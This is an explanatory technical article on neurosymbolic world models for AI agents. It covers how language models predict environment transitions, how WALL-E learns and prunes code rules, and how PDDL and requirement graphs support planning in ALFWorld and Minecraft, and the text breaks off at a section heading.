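# Neurosymbolic world models: language models combined with code rules, knowledge graphs and scene graphs for agent planning

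## What is a world model, and why not use a language model alone?

A world model predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. The agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, can use these predictions to compare courses of action before choosing one. Many recent agents run on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and a language model can itself make the predictions. A neurosymbolic world model combines a language model with symbols that a person can read and a computer can execute, such as short programs, tables of what each action requires, and maps of where things are. Whether adding these symbols is worth the effort depends on how well a language model predicts by itself. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2024, and their results seem to conflict because they tested different things.

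### One household task

An agent in a kitchen is told to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop. The kitchen is the environment. Its state is everything true of it at a given moment, such as that the lettuce is in the sink, the fridge is closed, and the agent is at the door with empty hands. An action is something the agent can do, such as "take lettuce 1 from sinkbasin 1". A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows.

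After each action the agent receives an observation, which usually contains less information than the state. This is called partial observability. For example, an agent in front of a closed fridge can see that the fridge is closed, but not what is in it. The agent therefore has to work with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the facts it has not observed. It might believe that the lettuce is probably in the fridge, could be in the sink, and is very unlikely to be in a drawer.

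The lettuce task follows a template from ALFWorld, a test environment used throughout the literature. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides a text game for each of 120 simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. In all six types of task, the agent must first find an object, often by opening drawers and cabinets, and in most it must then heat, cool, clean or deliver it. The game stores its state as a list of statements in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard notation for actions with preconditions and effects), for example that the fridge is closed and the lettuce is in the sink. The agent never sees this list and instead reads sentences like "You open the fridge 1". When an action fails, it reads only "Nothing happens".

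*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of text-based world models, defines a world model as a function from a state and a candidate action to a description of the next state, written s′ = M(s, a). When the outcome is uncertain, the function becomes a probability, P(s′ | s, a). *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang et al., 2024) divides the task into two steps, first judging whether the action is possible and then working out what it changes. For example, "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1" requires the agent to be holding the lettuce and standing at the fridge (the preconditions), and it makes the lettuce cool (the effect).

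### Predictor or author

A language model can serve as the function M, taking the state and the action as text and writing the next state. It can also write something else that serves as M, such as a program, which a computer then runs without the language model. Li and colleagues classify methods of building a world model by this distinction.

They also sort world models by how they represent states and changes. In natural language, the state after cooling might read "the lettuce is now cold and the agent is still holding it". A language model produces such sentences easily, but nothing ensures that each one is consistent with the last. A structured representation puts the same facts into fixed fields, so that lettuce 1 has a location (hand) and a temperature (cool), and a program can check whether a field is missing. Executable code also represents the change, as a function that sets the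 temperature to "cool" if the preconditions hold and otherwise changes nothing.

They sensibly recommend code when the dynamics are fixed and expressible in code, and a language model when the dynamics depend on broad everyday knowledge. A kitchen has both kinds. The conditions for cooling a lettuce are fixed, but predicting where the lettuce is likely to be requires knowing how people live. Li and colleagues call the combination of a code layer with a language-model layer underexplored.

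### What goes wrong when the language model predicts alone

Early tests of language models as world models were discouraging. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about science and common sense. For a balanced sample of about 3,000 transitions, they gave GPT-4 the current state, the action and, in most conditions, the rules of the game, and asked it for the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time.

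GPT-4 predicted the direct results of actions, such as a tap turning on, with up to 77.1% accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 49.7% for changes to objects that no one had acted on, such as a cup filling under the tap. The errors clustered on properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge to predict, such as temperature. Four of the researchers tried a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst and scored 80%, against roughly 50% for GPT-4.

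That model has long been superseded, but some of its failures persist in newer models, including inventing outcomes. As Xie and colleagues point out, language models train on text by people who live in a consistent physical world, so they often give plausible answers about it without tracking what happens in a particular case. Asked what an agent will see on opening the fridge, a model might say "a lettuce", which is plausible for fridges in general but may be false of this one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows the same weakness in much newer models. The team asked models to predict the output of terminals, websites, phones and other software environments, and a second language model graded each prediction against the real output. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. A model that the team trained specifically for this task, on more than ten million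 recorded interactions, scored 58.7. Of the five qualities graded, format and consistency were the strongest and factual accuracy was the weakest, so a typical prediction looks plausible but contains factual errors.

Language models also miss rules that come up rarely or require exact logic. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the correct next page in WebShop, a simulated online store. On questions about the store's search function, five open models of up to 20 billion parameters scored zero. Random guessing would score above zero on a multiple-choice test, which suggests that something steered the models to the wrong answers. Two smaller models still scored zero after fine-tuning (further training on examples from the store). GPT-5-mini scored 89.4%, so the difficulty is not inherent to language models.

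Knowledge that is correct in general can also be wrong in a particular environment. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an environment designed around this problem. It is based on Crafter, a survival game much like a flat Minecraft, in which the agent sees a 7-by-9 window of a 64-by-64 map and tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table. Mars changes Crafter's rules so that lava may be harmless, cows may attack, and mining stone may yield diamonds, two of which make a table. Automated checks confirm that every achievement remains reachable.

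Tang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent that alternates written reasoning with actions. It earned an average reward of 7.7 in the ordinary game and 0.7 when terrain, survival and crafting rules had all changed. When only the survival and crafting rules had changed, it earned 1.5 without the true rules in its prompt and 4.9 with them. Missing knowledge therefore explains a good part of the loss, but not all of it, because the same agent earned 7.9 in the ordinary game when its prompt included that game's rules. Reward is also an indirect measure of how well the agent predicts, since bad exploration and bad planning can lower it too.

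### The 99% result

In contrast to all this, the survey by Li and colleagues reports about 99% single-step accuracy in structured text environments. The figure comes from *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same two lead authors. They had GPT-4o play text games, recorded 40,000 runs in each of three of them, and fine-tuned two small open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the environment's next response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table gives results for the best prompted model and the better fine-tuned one. ScienceWorld is a game of elementary science tasks, TextWorld is a family of generated text adventures, and StableToolBench is a collection of calls to software tools.

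| Environment | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned model | Full starting state supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | yes |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | yes |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | no |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | no |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 49.3% | no |

The performance gap between prompted and fine-tuned models overstates the difference in their understanding. GPT-5 scored 35% on ALFWorld with no examples and 67% with three. Three examples can hardly teach a model how kitchens work, but they can teach it how ALFWorld phrases its replies.

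The last column matters more. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the researchers gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, such as the contents of a closed fridge. This largely removed the problem of partial observability. No other environment in the table supplied that description, and accuracy stayed below 80% in all of them. The comparison is imperfect because WebShop and StableToolBench are also far more open-ended, and exact match in TextWorld penalises harmless rewording. Still, the 99% accuracy reflects learning fixed rules from plenty of data when the relevant facts are provided. That is a real achievement, and it refutes the idea that language models cannot learn dynamics. However, a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar kitchen has neither the 40,000 runs nor a list of what is in the drawers.

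### From one step to fifty

Even 99% accuracy per prediction can be too low for a long plan. If errors are independent, a chain of 50 predictions at that accuracy contains no error with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Fifty steps is a realistic length because Shridhar and colleagues set it as the limit for a training episode. Over that many steps, small differences in one-step accuracy have a large effect. At ALFWorld's 99.87%, the chain is free of errors 94% of the time, at ScienceWorld's 98.6% about half the time, and at 77%, the best prompted score on ALFWorld, practically never. Wang and colleagues did the same calculation for GPT-4 in 2024 and got less than 1% after ten steps.

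The independence assumption can fail in either direction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the pessimistic case: each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so one error leads to others. If the model wrongly places the lettuce in the fridge at step 3, all its later predictions about the lettuce build on that error. Losing a fact can do as much harm as inventing one. According to *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), models that predict several steps at once can produce intermediate states that are plausible but omit information needed later, such as a description of the kitchen that no longer mentions that the lettuce is cold.

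At best, many of a world model's errors do not affect the plan. Li and colleagues tested this with their fine-tuned models by having agents act inside the world model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the replayed plans succeeded 96% as often as plans made in the real environment for ALFWorld, and 92% as often for TextWorld. The one-step score in TextWorld was 70.6%, so if errors were independent and each one ruined the plan, nearly every ten-step plan would have failed. In WebShop the ratio was only 67%, but for one agent it rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the researchers started the simulation from real search results.

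Other measurements fall in between. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often simulated states passed a check early and late in a run. For ordinary language models, the rate fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For models that fill in a whole text at once rather than writing it from left to right, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. Both kinds of model drifted, but far less than the multiplication would suggest.

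The steepest decline appears in a benchmark of 2026 models. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight of them to predict how small simulated worlds would evolve and compared each answer with the exact result from the program running the world. The predictions were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented changes. Without feedback, the score fell over a run from 0.68 to 0.44 when the models had the explicit rules, and from 0.27 to 0.04 when they had only loose descriptions. When the models learned the true outcome after every step, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even with the loose descriptions. Half of the eight were "Flash" versions, which vendors keep small and fast, so the pattern is more useful than the absolute scores, which may understate what the best models can do.

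It suggests two remedies. One is to observe the world often, as in model-predictive control: the agent predicts the results of several candidate actions, executes only the first step of the best plan, observes what happened and plans again. This limits how far an error can spread, but it does not help if the first step is itself a mistake that cannot be undone. The other remedy is to state the rules explicitly, so that a program can compute exact values, which programs do well. With only loose descriptions, the models of Chen and colleagues could often tell which rules would apply, but they mostly got the resulting values wrong.

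### The explicit structures, and what they lack

Explicit knowledge about the lettuce task can take several forms. A code rule is a short program that checks one kind of transition. For example, it would return "fails" whenever the agent tries to cool the lettuce without holding it. The agents in *WALL-E* (2024) and *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) learn such rules from experience and use them to correct a language model's predictions. A code world model is a larger program that computes the whole next state, so the agent doesn't need a language model to predict it.

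A knowledge graph is a set of labelled links between things. In this literature, it mostly holds general facts about what actions and items require, consume or produce. For example, a "requires" link from "cool" to "fridge" would apply to any lettuce in any kitchen. A scene graph records the particular objects in one environment, with their states and positions. It would record that lettuce 1 is in sinkbasin 1 and that fridge 1 is closed, and it would have to be updated as soon as the agent picked up the lettuce.

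Each of these structures is limited on its own. Zhao and colleagues note that purely symbolic world models always obey their rules but generalise poorly to complex or random environments, and lack the knowledge of meaning needed to predict rich text. A symbolic model of a kitchen with entries only for fridges and sinks can't predict anything about an ice bucket. Unless it includes information about where people keep lettuce, it gives an agent no reason to search the fridge before the bathroom cabinet. It also depends on grounding, which means that a person or another system must first link a symbol such as "lettuce 1" to the actual object on the shelf. Each new environment needs its own rules, and if one of them is wrong, the program repeats the mistake until the rule is fixed.

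## How do learned code rules correct a language model?

An agent can learn rules from its own failures, so nobody has to write them by hand for each new environment. *WALL-E* introduced a method for this in October 2024, and the same team extended it in April 2025 as WALL-E 2.0. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published the extended version later that year under the name WALL-E. In both versions, a language model remains the main predictor and the rules only have to cover its errors, which keeps the rule sets small. The first version, WALL-E 1.0, ended up with six rules for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make better tools from them, and eleven for the households of ALFWorld.

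### From a failed action to a rule

Before each action, the language model predicts whether the action will succeed and what the next state will be. After the agent acts, an ordinary program compares the prediction with what happened and sorts the transition into one of two groups, correctly predicted or incorrectly predicted.

WALL-E 1.0 then gives a language model a batch of real transitions and the rules found so far, and prompts it for new rules. Each new rule must come with a method for checking it. For example, one Minecraft rule is that mining fails if the tool is not in the inventory, and its method looks for the tool's name in the inventory field. Early rules rest on little data, so the language model then compares the rules with the transitions again and repairs or drops those that conflict with them.

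The prompt also requires rules that mention no specific item or tool, but the learned rules only partly meet this requirement. WALL-E 1.0 learned a single rule for opening things in ALFWorld, which is that the agent must be standing at an object to open it. WALL-E 2.0 learned separate versions of this rule for fridges and drawers, and none for cabinets.

Finally, the language model translates each rule into a Python function. The function takes the state and the action and returns three values: a sentence of feedback, a success flag (true or false) and a suggestion for what to do instead. Here is one of the Minecraft rules, shortened and with its messages reworded:

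```python
def check_mining_tool(state, action):
    if action["name"] != "mine":
        return "Not a mining action.", True, ""
    tool = action["args"]["tool"]
    material = next(iter(action["args"]["obj"]))
    answer = LLM_request(
        f"Can a {tool} mine {material}? Answer True or False.")
    if answer == "False":
        return (f"A {tool} cannot mine {material}.", False,
                f"Get a tool that can mine {material}.")
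    return "The tool is suitable.", True, ""
```

If the action is not mining, the function returns "true", which here means only that the rule found no problem. If the action is mining, the function sends a question to GPT-4 and uses the answer. The rule itself contains no facts about pickaxes. It presumably helps by asking that one question every time the action is mining, because a language model can contain the fact that a stone pickaxe is too weak for diamond and still fail to use it when predicting a whole state at once.

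Two of the six Minecraft rules work this way. The other four only read fields, so their results do not depend on the language model's answers. This difference matters most when those answers are wrong. One rule that WALL-E 2.0 learned in Mars, the survival game with altered rules, queries the language model for the materials a tool requires. If the recipe has been altered, the model is likely to return the ordinary one, which is the mistake the rule should prevent. Another rule in the set avoids this by looking up the recipe in a knowledge graph that the agent has built from experience.

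A rule that only reads fields can also check less than it seems to. The Minecraft rule for crafting compares the inventory with the materials listed in the agent's command. If the agent lists the wrong materials for a recipe but has them in its inventory, the rule still accepts the command.

All of this requires a state with named fields. Minecraft's research interface provides them, but ALFWorld provides only sentences, so the team wrote scripts to convert the text into fields such as "item in hand" and "current position". *WALL-E* presents the method as independent of the environment, but someone has to do this conversion for each new one.

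### Why the rules predict only success or failure

WALL-E splits a prediction into the result of the action (success or failure) and the details of the next state. Rule learning uses only the result, which is either right or wrong. The details are complex and partly random, so comparing full states would turn up many differences that no rule could explain.

The learned rules capture an action's preconditions but leave its effects to the language model, so they cannot correct a wrongly predicted effect. Suppose an agent cools a lettuce, and the language model correctly predicts success but describes the lettuce as still warm. The program counts this transition as a correct prediction, so no rule will address the error. The same applies when mining stone in Mars yields a diamond, because the mining succeeded even if the language model predicted a different item.

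The rules also correct only wrong predictions of success. The design allows rules that predict success, but the prompt's instructions cover only conditions under which an action fails, and all the published rules are of this kind. When the model wrongly predicts failure, the rules cannot correct it, and the agent may never try an action that would have worked.

Learned rules also handle random outcomes poorly. In Minecraft, gathering resources at night often fails because hostile creatures attack, but sometimes it works. WALL-E 1.0 learned that gathering fails whenever the light is below its maximum. The team acknowledges that the method cannot represent chance and usually treats such cases as failures. Such a rule also tends to go uncorrected, because once it is in force, the agent waits for morning and no longer collects the night-time successes that would refute it.

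### Pruning the rules

A language model asked for as many rules as possible will produce some that are wrong and many that overlap. A program therefore selects which rules to keep, without help from the language model. *WALL-E* describes this selection as a maximum-coverage problem, in which a few rules must together fix as many of the language model's mispredictions as possible.

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if rule i fixes misprediction j, and 0 otherwise. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps rule i, and let yⱼ be 1 if it counts misprediction j as fixed. The program tries to maximise

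Σⱼ yⱼ − λ Σᵢ xᵢ, subject to yⱼ ≤ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ for every j.

The first sum counts the mispredictions fixed. The second counts the rules kept, and λ is a very small positive number, so an extra rule is worth keeping if it fixes even one more misprediction. Under the constraint, a misprediction counts as fixed only if at least one kept rule fixes it. WALL-E 2.0 drops the λ term and caps the number of rules instead.

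Both versions solve the problem with a greedy algorithm. In each round, the program adds the rule that fixes the most mispredictions not yet fixed, and it stops when no rule would fix any more. Take six mispredictions and four candidate rules:

| Rule | Mispredictions it fixes | New fixes, round 1 | New fixes, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | already kept |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 |
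| C | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 |

The program keeps A in round 1 and C in round 2, which together fix all six mispredictions. B fixes more mispredictions than C, but the program drops it because A already fixes two of B's three. This is the best possible choice here, but greedy selection can miss the best one in other cases. If one rule fixed mispredictions 1 to 4, another fixed 1, 2 and 5, and a third fixed 3, 4 and 6, the program would start with the largest and keep all three, although the two smaller rules would be enough. For sets of about ten rules, the waste is minor.

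Neither published rule set for ALFWorld contains a rule about cooling, even though cooling a lettuce is one of the standard tasks. This is probably because the language model already predicted cooling actions well, and selection by coverage drops any rule that corrects none of the model's errors.

### What happens to a rule that spoils correct predictions?

The formula alone has a serious flaw, because it counts the mispredictions a rule fixes but ignores the correct predictions it spoils. Suppose the six mispredictions above were all actions that the language model wrongly expected to succeed. A rule that predicts every action will fail would fix all six, and it would even beat A and C because it is only one rule.

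WALL-E 1.0 prevents this by checking the rules before the coverage step. The program runs every rule on all the recorded transitions, including those the language model predicted correctly, and discards any rule that makes a mistake. According to an appendix, a failure rule is "active" only when it returns "false", meaning that it predicts a failure. The rule is mistaken if the action succeeded, and transitions on which it is inactive do not count for or against it. WALL-E 2.0 uses the same criterion, and the team's conference slides for *WALL-E* also describe pruning as verification plus maximum coverage. The software the team released in October 2024 does not provide further evidence, because it was a demonstration that learned rules only in natural language, according to the project page for *WALL-E*.

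A rule is removed if it spoils even one correct prediction in the record, however many mispredictions it fixes. But the check can miss exceptions that were never recorded. If gathering at night works one time in five, five recorded attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a rule against gathering at night will then pass.

A questionable rule from Mars may have been kept in a similar way. It reports a failure whenever the agent tries to place a table while another table is in view. This is good advice, since reusing the old table saves materials, but it is doubtful as a prediction about the game. By the stated criterion, the rule could be kept only if no recorded transition showed the agent placing a second table near the first.

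The check also covers only the success flag. The feedback and the suggestion reach the agent untested, and they can be wrong even when the flag is right. For example, one ALFWorld rule from WALL-E 2.0 correctly predicts that heating will fail if the agent is holding the food but is not at the microwave. Its suggestion is to put the food in the microwave first. But WALL-E 1.0 had learned that the agent must be holding the food to heat it, so an agent that followed the suggestion would fail again.

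### Mining a diamond

The rules take effect during model-predictive control, the cycle of predicting, acting and planning again. *WALL-E* illustrates this with a Minecraft agent that has to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe.

WALL-E starts with no rules. The agent makes a plan, and the language model predicts that each step will work. But a mining step fails in the real game because the tool is unsuitable. WALL-E learns the rule shown above from this mismatch between prediction and outcome.

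On a later attempt, the agent proposes to mine the diamond with a stone pickaxe. The language model that serves as the world model again predicts success. The program then runs the code rules on the same state and action. The rule about owning the tool is inactive because the stone pickaxe is in the inventory. The rule about suitable tools returns "false", which makes it active and contradicts the prediction. The program replaces the predicted success with a failure and sends the agent the feedback and the suggestion. The agent then changes its plan to use an iron pickaxe. If it had no iron pickaxe, the rule about owning the tool would become active, and the agent would have to add steps for making one. Other rules would check those steps, for example whether the agent has the materials and is using the right crafting station.

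This exchange takes some computation but uses no time or materials in the game. Without the rule, the agent would have had to dig down to the diamond to find out that its pickaxe was useless.

In theory, model-predictive control chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. In the Minecraft experiments, an action earned 1 if the world model predicted success and 0 if it predicted failure. That reward measures only whether a plan is feasible, so the language model has to propose actions that lead toward a diamond.

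In ALFWorld and Mars, the agent looks only one step ahead, so model-predictive control amounts to checking the next action and asking for another if it would fail. This keeps errors from accumulating over long chains of predictions, but the agent can't detect that a feasible action leads to a dead end ten steps later.

The override is also limited because it applies to the prediction, not the action. In WALL-E 2.0, the agent revises its proposal until the world model accepts it or the agent reaches a revision limit. If it reaches the limit, it executes its latest proposal anyway. This keeps a wrong rule from blocking the agent forever, but it also means the agent can sometimes act against a correct one.

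### How many mistakes the rules fix

The most direct test of the learned rules is the share of the language model's mistakes they correct. To measure this, the team had a language model predict transitions from test tasks without the rules, collected its wrong predictions, and checked how many the rules fixed. In Minecraft, *WALL-E* reports that the rules corrected 100% of mistakes in gathering and 91% in fighting after one round of learning. Mining and crafting took several rounds to reach 96% and 87%. In Mars, the share rose from zero to 92.3% over five episodes.

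Since the published rules only predict failure, these high figures suggest that nearly all of the language model's mistakes came from expecting actions to work that did not. The figures show how many mistakes the rules corrected on new transitions but, like the coverage formula, leave out how many correct predictions the rules overturned, so a rule predicting that every action fails would score very well. To judge the effect of those overturned predictions, one has to look at whether the agents completed more tasks.

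### Results in ALFWorld

The abstract of the published *WALL-E* reports that WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of the ALFWorld test tasks after four rounds of learning. WALL-E 1.0 had reached 95% after six rounds, and people score 91%. Both versions ran on GPT-3.5-Instruct, a weak model even at the time, so the result shows that a good checking procedure can make up for much of a model's weakness.

It is weaker evidence for learned rules in particular. An earlier agent called RAFA also reached 95% without learning any rules. It prompts a language model to predict future states and plans with those predictions. The difference between 95% and 98% is about four of the 134 test tasks, and the sampling error for a single run at 95% is about two percentage points. Because several agents now score this close to 100%, ALFWorld can no longer distinguish good methods from slightly better ones.

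Results also varied by type of task, which the averages don't show. WALL-E 1.0 completed every task that involved finding and moving two objects, while RAFA completed 82% and several other agents about half. On tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, RAFA completed 100% and WALL-E 1.0 completed 85%.

### Which parts make the difference

Minecraft and Mars leave more room for improvement. In Minecraft, the team trained WALL-E 1.0 on 30 tasks and tested it on 24 others, four at each of six levels from wooden tools to redstone devices. The agent started each task with an empty inventory and had ten minutes to finish. Running on GPT-4o, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 54% for an earlier agent that retrieves similar successful plans from memory.

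The team then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The next table gives the results for WALL-E 1.0 in Minecraft and WALL-E 2.0 in Mars. "Symbols" means the learned rules in Minecraft, and the rules and both kinds of graph in Mars. The Mars figures are average rewards over the seven types of altered world.

| Symbols given to the agent? | World model | Minecraft success | Mars reward |
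|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 37% | 3.6 |
| no | language model alone | 38% | 3.8 |
| yes | none | 61% | 5.5 |
| no | language model with symbols | 69% | 6.7 |
| yes | language model with symbols | 67% | 6.3 |

The clearest result is in the second row, where a language model that checks plans without rules adds almost nothing. This makes sense if the planner and the checker share misconceptions. A model that proposes to mine diamond with a stone pickaxe will probably also predict that it works. The benefit comes from what the system has learned in the environment.

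It is less clear that the symbols work better in the world model than in the agent. In Minecraft, the average difference is 8 percentage points, but three quarters of it comes from the four test tasks at the golden tools level, where success rose from 33% to 69%. At the iron level, success fell from 67% to 63%.

In Mars, the difference between 5.5 and 6.7 is larger than chance would easily explain. Assuming nine trials in each type of world, the spread reported for WALL-E 2.0 implies a standard error of about a third of a point for its average. (By the same estimate, 6.7 and 6.3 are indistinguishable.) But the comparison between 5.5 and 6.7 may not isolate the effect of where the symbols are placed. With symbols in the agent only, the system earned a reward of 5.5 and scored 7.4% on a second measure, which gives more weight to rare achievements. Both numbers match those reported for induction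 from reflection, an agent by Tang and colleagues that writes its rules in natural language and stores past plans. If that row repeats the earlier agent's results, the comparison is between two different systems. In the rows without symbols or a world model, the Minecraft results exactly match those of DEPS, an earlier planner, and the Mars results exactly match those of Reflexion, an earlier agent that writes comments on its own failures.

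The world model requires extra computation, and in Minecraft it reduced the total only on the harder tasks. For wooden tools, the full system used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, compared with 16,000 when the rules were in the agent and there was no world model. For diamond tools, it used 59,000 compared with 102,000, because the agent needed fewer new attempts.

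### One bad rule among many

Without pruning its rules, WALL-E 2.0 earned a reward of 1.5 in Mars, less than half of the 3.6 it earned with no symbols.

This is partly because any single active failure rule can override the language model, so the false alarms of all the rules add up. If each of 20 rules wrongly rejected a good action 5% of the time, independently of the others, a good action would pass all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). When a rule is missing, the agent fails an attempt and can then learn from it, but a wrong rule can keep the agent from getting wood or stone, which most of the achievements in Mars depend on.

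In the team's other tests, keeping more of the rules that had passed the check against recorded transitions raised the reward. It was 4.3 with the set capped at one rule, 5.7 with three, 6.2 with five, and 6.7 with no cap, when the program kept six. The damage in the unpruned set therefore probably came from incorrect rules rather than from the number of rules, which would make the check more important than the coverage formula. The team did not test the check and the formula separately.

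Raw numbers are the safest guide to all these comparisons, because several of the published percentages divide the gain by the final value instead of the starting value, which understates the improvement. WALL-E 2.0's reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7, and the published improvement of 46.3% is the gain of 3.1 divided by 6.7. Dividing by 3.6, as is customary, gives 86%. The abstract of *WALL-E* also reports a gain in Mars of up to 51.6% "of success rate", although Mars measures rewards and achievement scores. That figure matches the gap between the scores of WALL-E 2.0 (15.3%) and induction from reflection (7.4%), divided by 15.3.

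The last of these tests separated the rules from the graphs. With code rules alone, WALL-E 2.0 earned a reward of 5.1 in Mars and completed 95% of tasks in ALFWorld. With the knowledge graph and scene graph alone, it earned 4.4 and completed 88%. With both, it earned 6.7 and completed 98%. The comparison somewhat understates the graphs' value, because without rules the system could only add them to the language model's prompt as text, and nothing ensured that its output was consistent with them. Adding the graphs to the rules raised the reward in Mars by 1.6, about as much as the rules alone had added to the agent's original 3.6.

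## What does a graph of preconditions and effects add?

A code rule can predict that crafting an iron pickaxe will fail for lack of iron, but it doesn't contain the earlier steps needed to make it succeed. To find those steps, an agent has to know what every action requires and changes, in a form that a program can search backward from the goal. Planning researchers write this knowledge as full action models, usually in PDDL. Agents in games like Minecraft more often store a simpler graph of which items require which others. WALL-E 2.0 uses one of these simpler graphs, which together with a scene graph raised the agent's reward in the Mars environment.

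### An action as three sets of facts

PDDL describes a state as a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(a), which must all be in the state. It also has a set of facts it adds, add(a), and a set of facts it deletes, del(a). If the state s contains every precondition, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The program removes from s the facts that the action deletes, then adds those it makes true. If a precondition is missing from s, the action is impossible. This scheme comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. PDDL extends it, for example by allowing preconditions that contain "or".

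Here is the action of picking something up in a kitchen:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?o - item ?r - receptacle)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?r) (in ?o ?r) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?o)
               (not (in ?o ?r))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The words with question marks are variables, and "not" in the effect marks a deletion. Suppose the agent is at the sink with an empty hand, and a cold lettuce is in the sink. The "take" action adds the fact that the agent is holding the lettuce and deletes the facts that the lettuce is in the sink and that the hand is empty. The lettuce is still cold because "take" doesn't change its temperature, and in PDDL a fact stays in the state until an action deletes it.

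Whoever writes the model therefore has to get the deletions right. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDDLCoder* that a "move" action in PDDL often names the old location as well as the new one. The agent only needs to know where it is going, but the effect needs the old location to delete it. Without that deletion, the model would place the agent in two places at once, and a planner could produce impossible plans.

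Xie and colleagues used the same scheme with sentences in place of formal facts. They fine-tuned one language model to predict an action's preconditions and another to predict its effects. GPT-4 then added the effects to the state description and deleted whatever contradicted them. Each deletion therefore depended on GPT-4 detecting a contradiction, whereas a PDDL author specifies each deletion once for all lettuces and sinks.

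### What fits on an edge

*WALL-E 2.0* stores the requirements it learns as edges of the form (u, v, label), where the label can be "require", "consume" or "enable". A language model looks for regularities in the agent's recorded attempts. If the agent always fails to make item A unless it has x units of B and y units of C, the language model adds the edges (B, A, require x) and (C, A, require y). A later step translates the graph into code rules that check proposed actions.

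Edges hold quantities easily, which basic PDDL does not, since its facts are only true or false (an extension adds numbers). Otherwise, edges can express much less than PDDL. Two "require" edges into the same item mean that the agent needs both things, so edges cannot express "or". For example, a Minecraft furnace burns coal, charcoal or planks. Three edges would mean that the agent needs all three fuels, and a single edge from coal would send an agent with plenty of planks to look for coal. An edge also cannot express a condition, such as a door that requires a key only when it is locked. The "consume" label covers materials that an action uses up, but not other facts that the action makes false, such as a hand being empty.

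One way to recover some of this is to let an edge start from several nodes at once. *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses such a "hyperedge" to link a set of conditions to one result. A second hyperedge into the same result can serve as an alternative, but hyperedges still can't represent deletions.

AGEL-Comp also handles failures more cautiously. Finding that an action always fails unless some condition holds is weak evidence when several conditions were missing at once, because the failures don't show which one mattered. After an unexpected result, AGEL-Comp therefore searches its memory for a case where the same action had the expected result. It attributes the unexpected result to a fact only if that fact is the only difference between the two situations. For example, if the agent loses health while approaching a coin next to a fire, it attributes the loss to the fire if its memory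 contains an otherwise identical approach without one, and learns nothing from the loss if it doesn't.

### From an iron pickaxe back to the trees

The main use of a requirement graph is to plan backward from a goal. Suppose an agent with an empty inventory wants an iron pickaxe. The table traces Minecraft's recipes from the pickaxe back to the raw materials, leaving out furnace fuel.

| Item | Number needed | What it requires |
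|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks, crafting table |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 1 iron ore each, furnace |
| Iron ore | 3 | stone pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks, crafting table |
| Furnace | 1 | 8 cobblestones, crafting table |
| Cobblestone | 3 + 8 = 11 | wooden pickaxe |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table |
| Stick | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 planks for every 4 sticks |
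| Crafting table | 1 | 4 planks |
| Plank | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 1 log for every 4 planks |
| Log | 3 | nothing |

The program has to add up all the uses of an item before it works out that item's own requirements. Six sticks take two batches, which use four planks. If the program worked out the sticks for each pickaxe separately, it would plan three batches and waste two planks. It also has to treat tools as reusable, so that one crafting table is enough for four recipes. Reading the table's rows from the bottom up gives an order in which the agent can collect and make everything.

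People make mistakes in this kind of bookkeeping too. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a human-written plan for mining a diamond, which requires the same pickaxe. The plan lists three iron ores as a requirement, but its steps mine only two. It also lists 21 planks, about twice what the recipes need, although some of that wood may serve as fuel.

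### XENON starts from a bad guess

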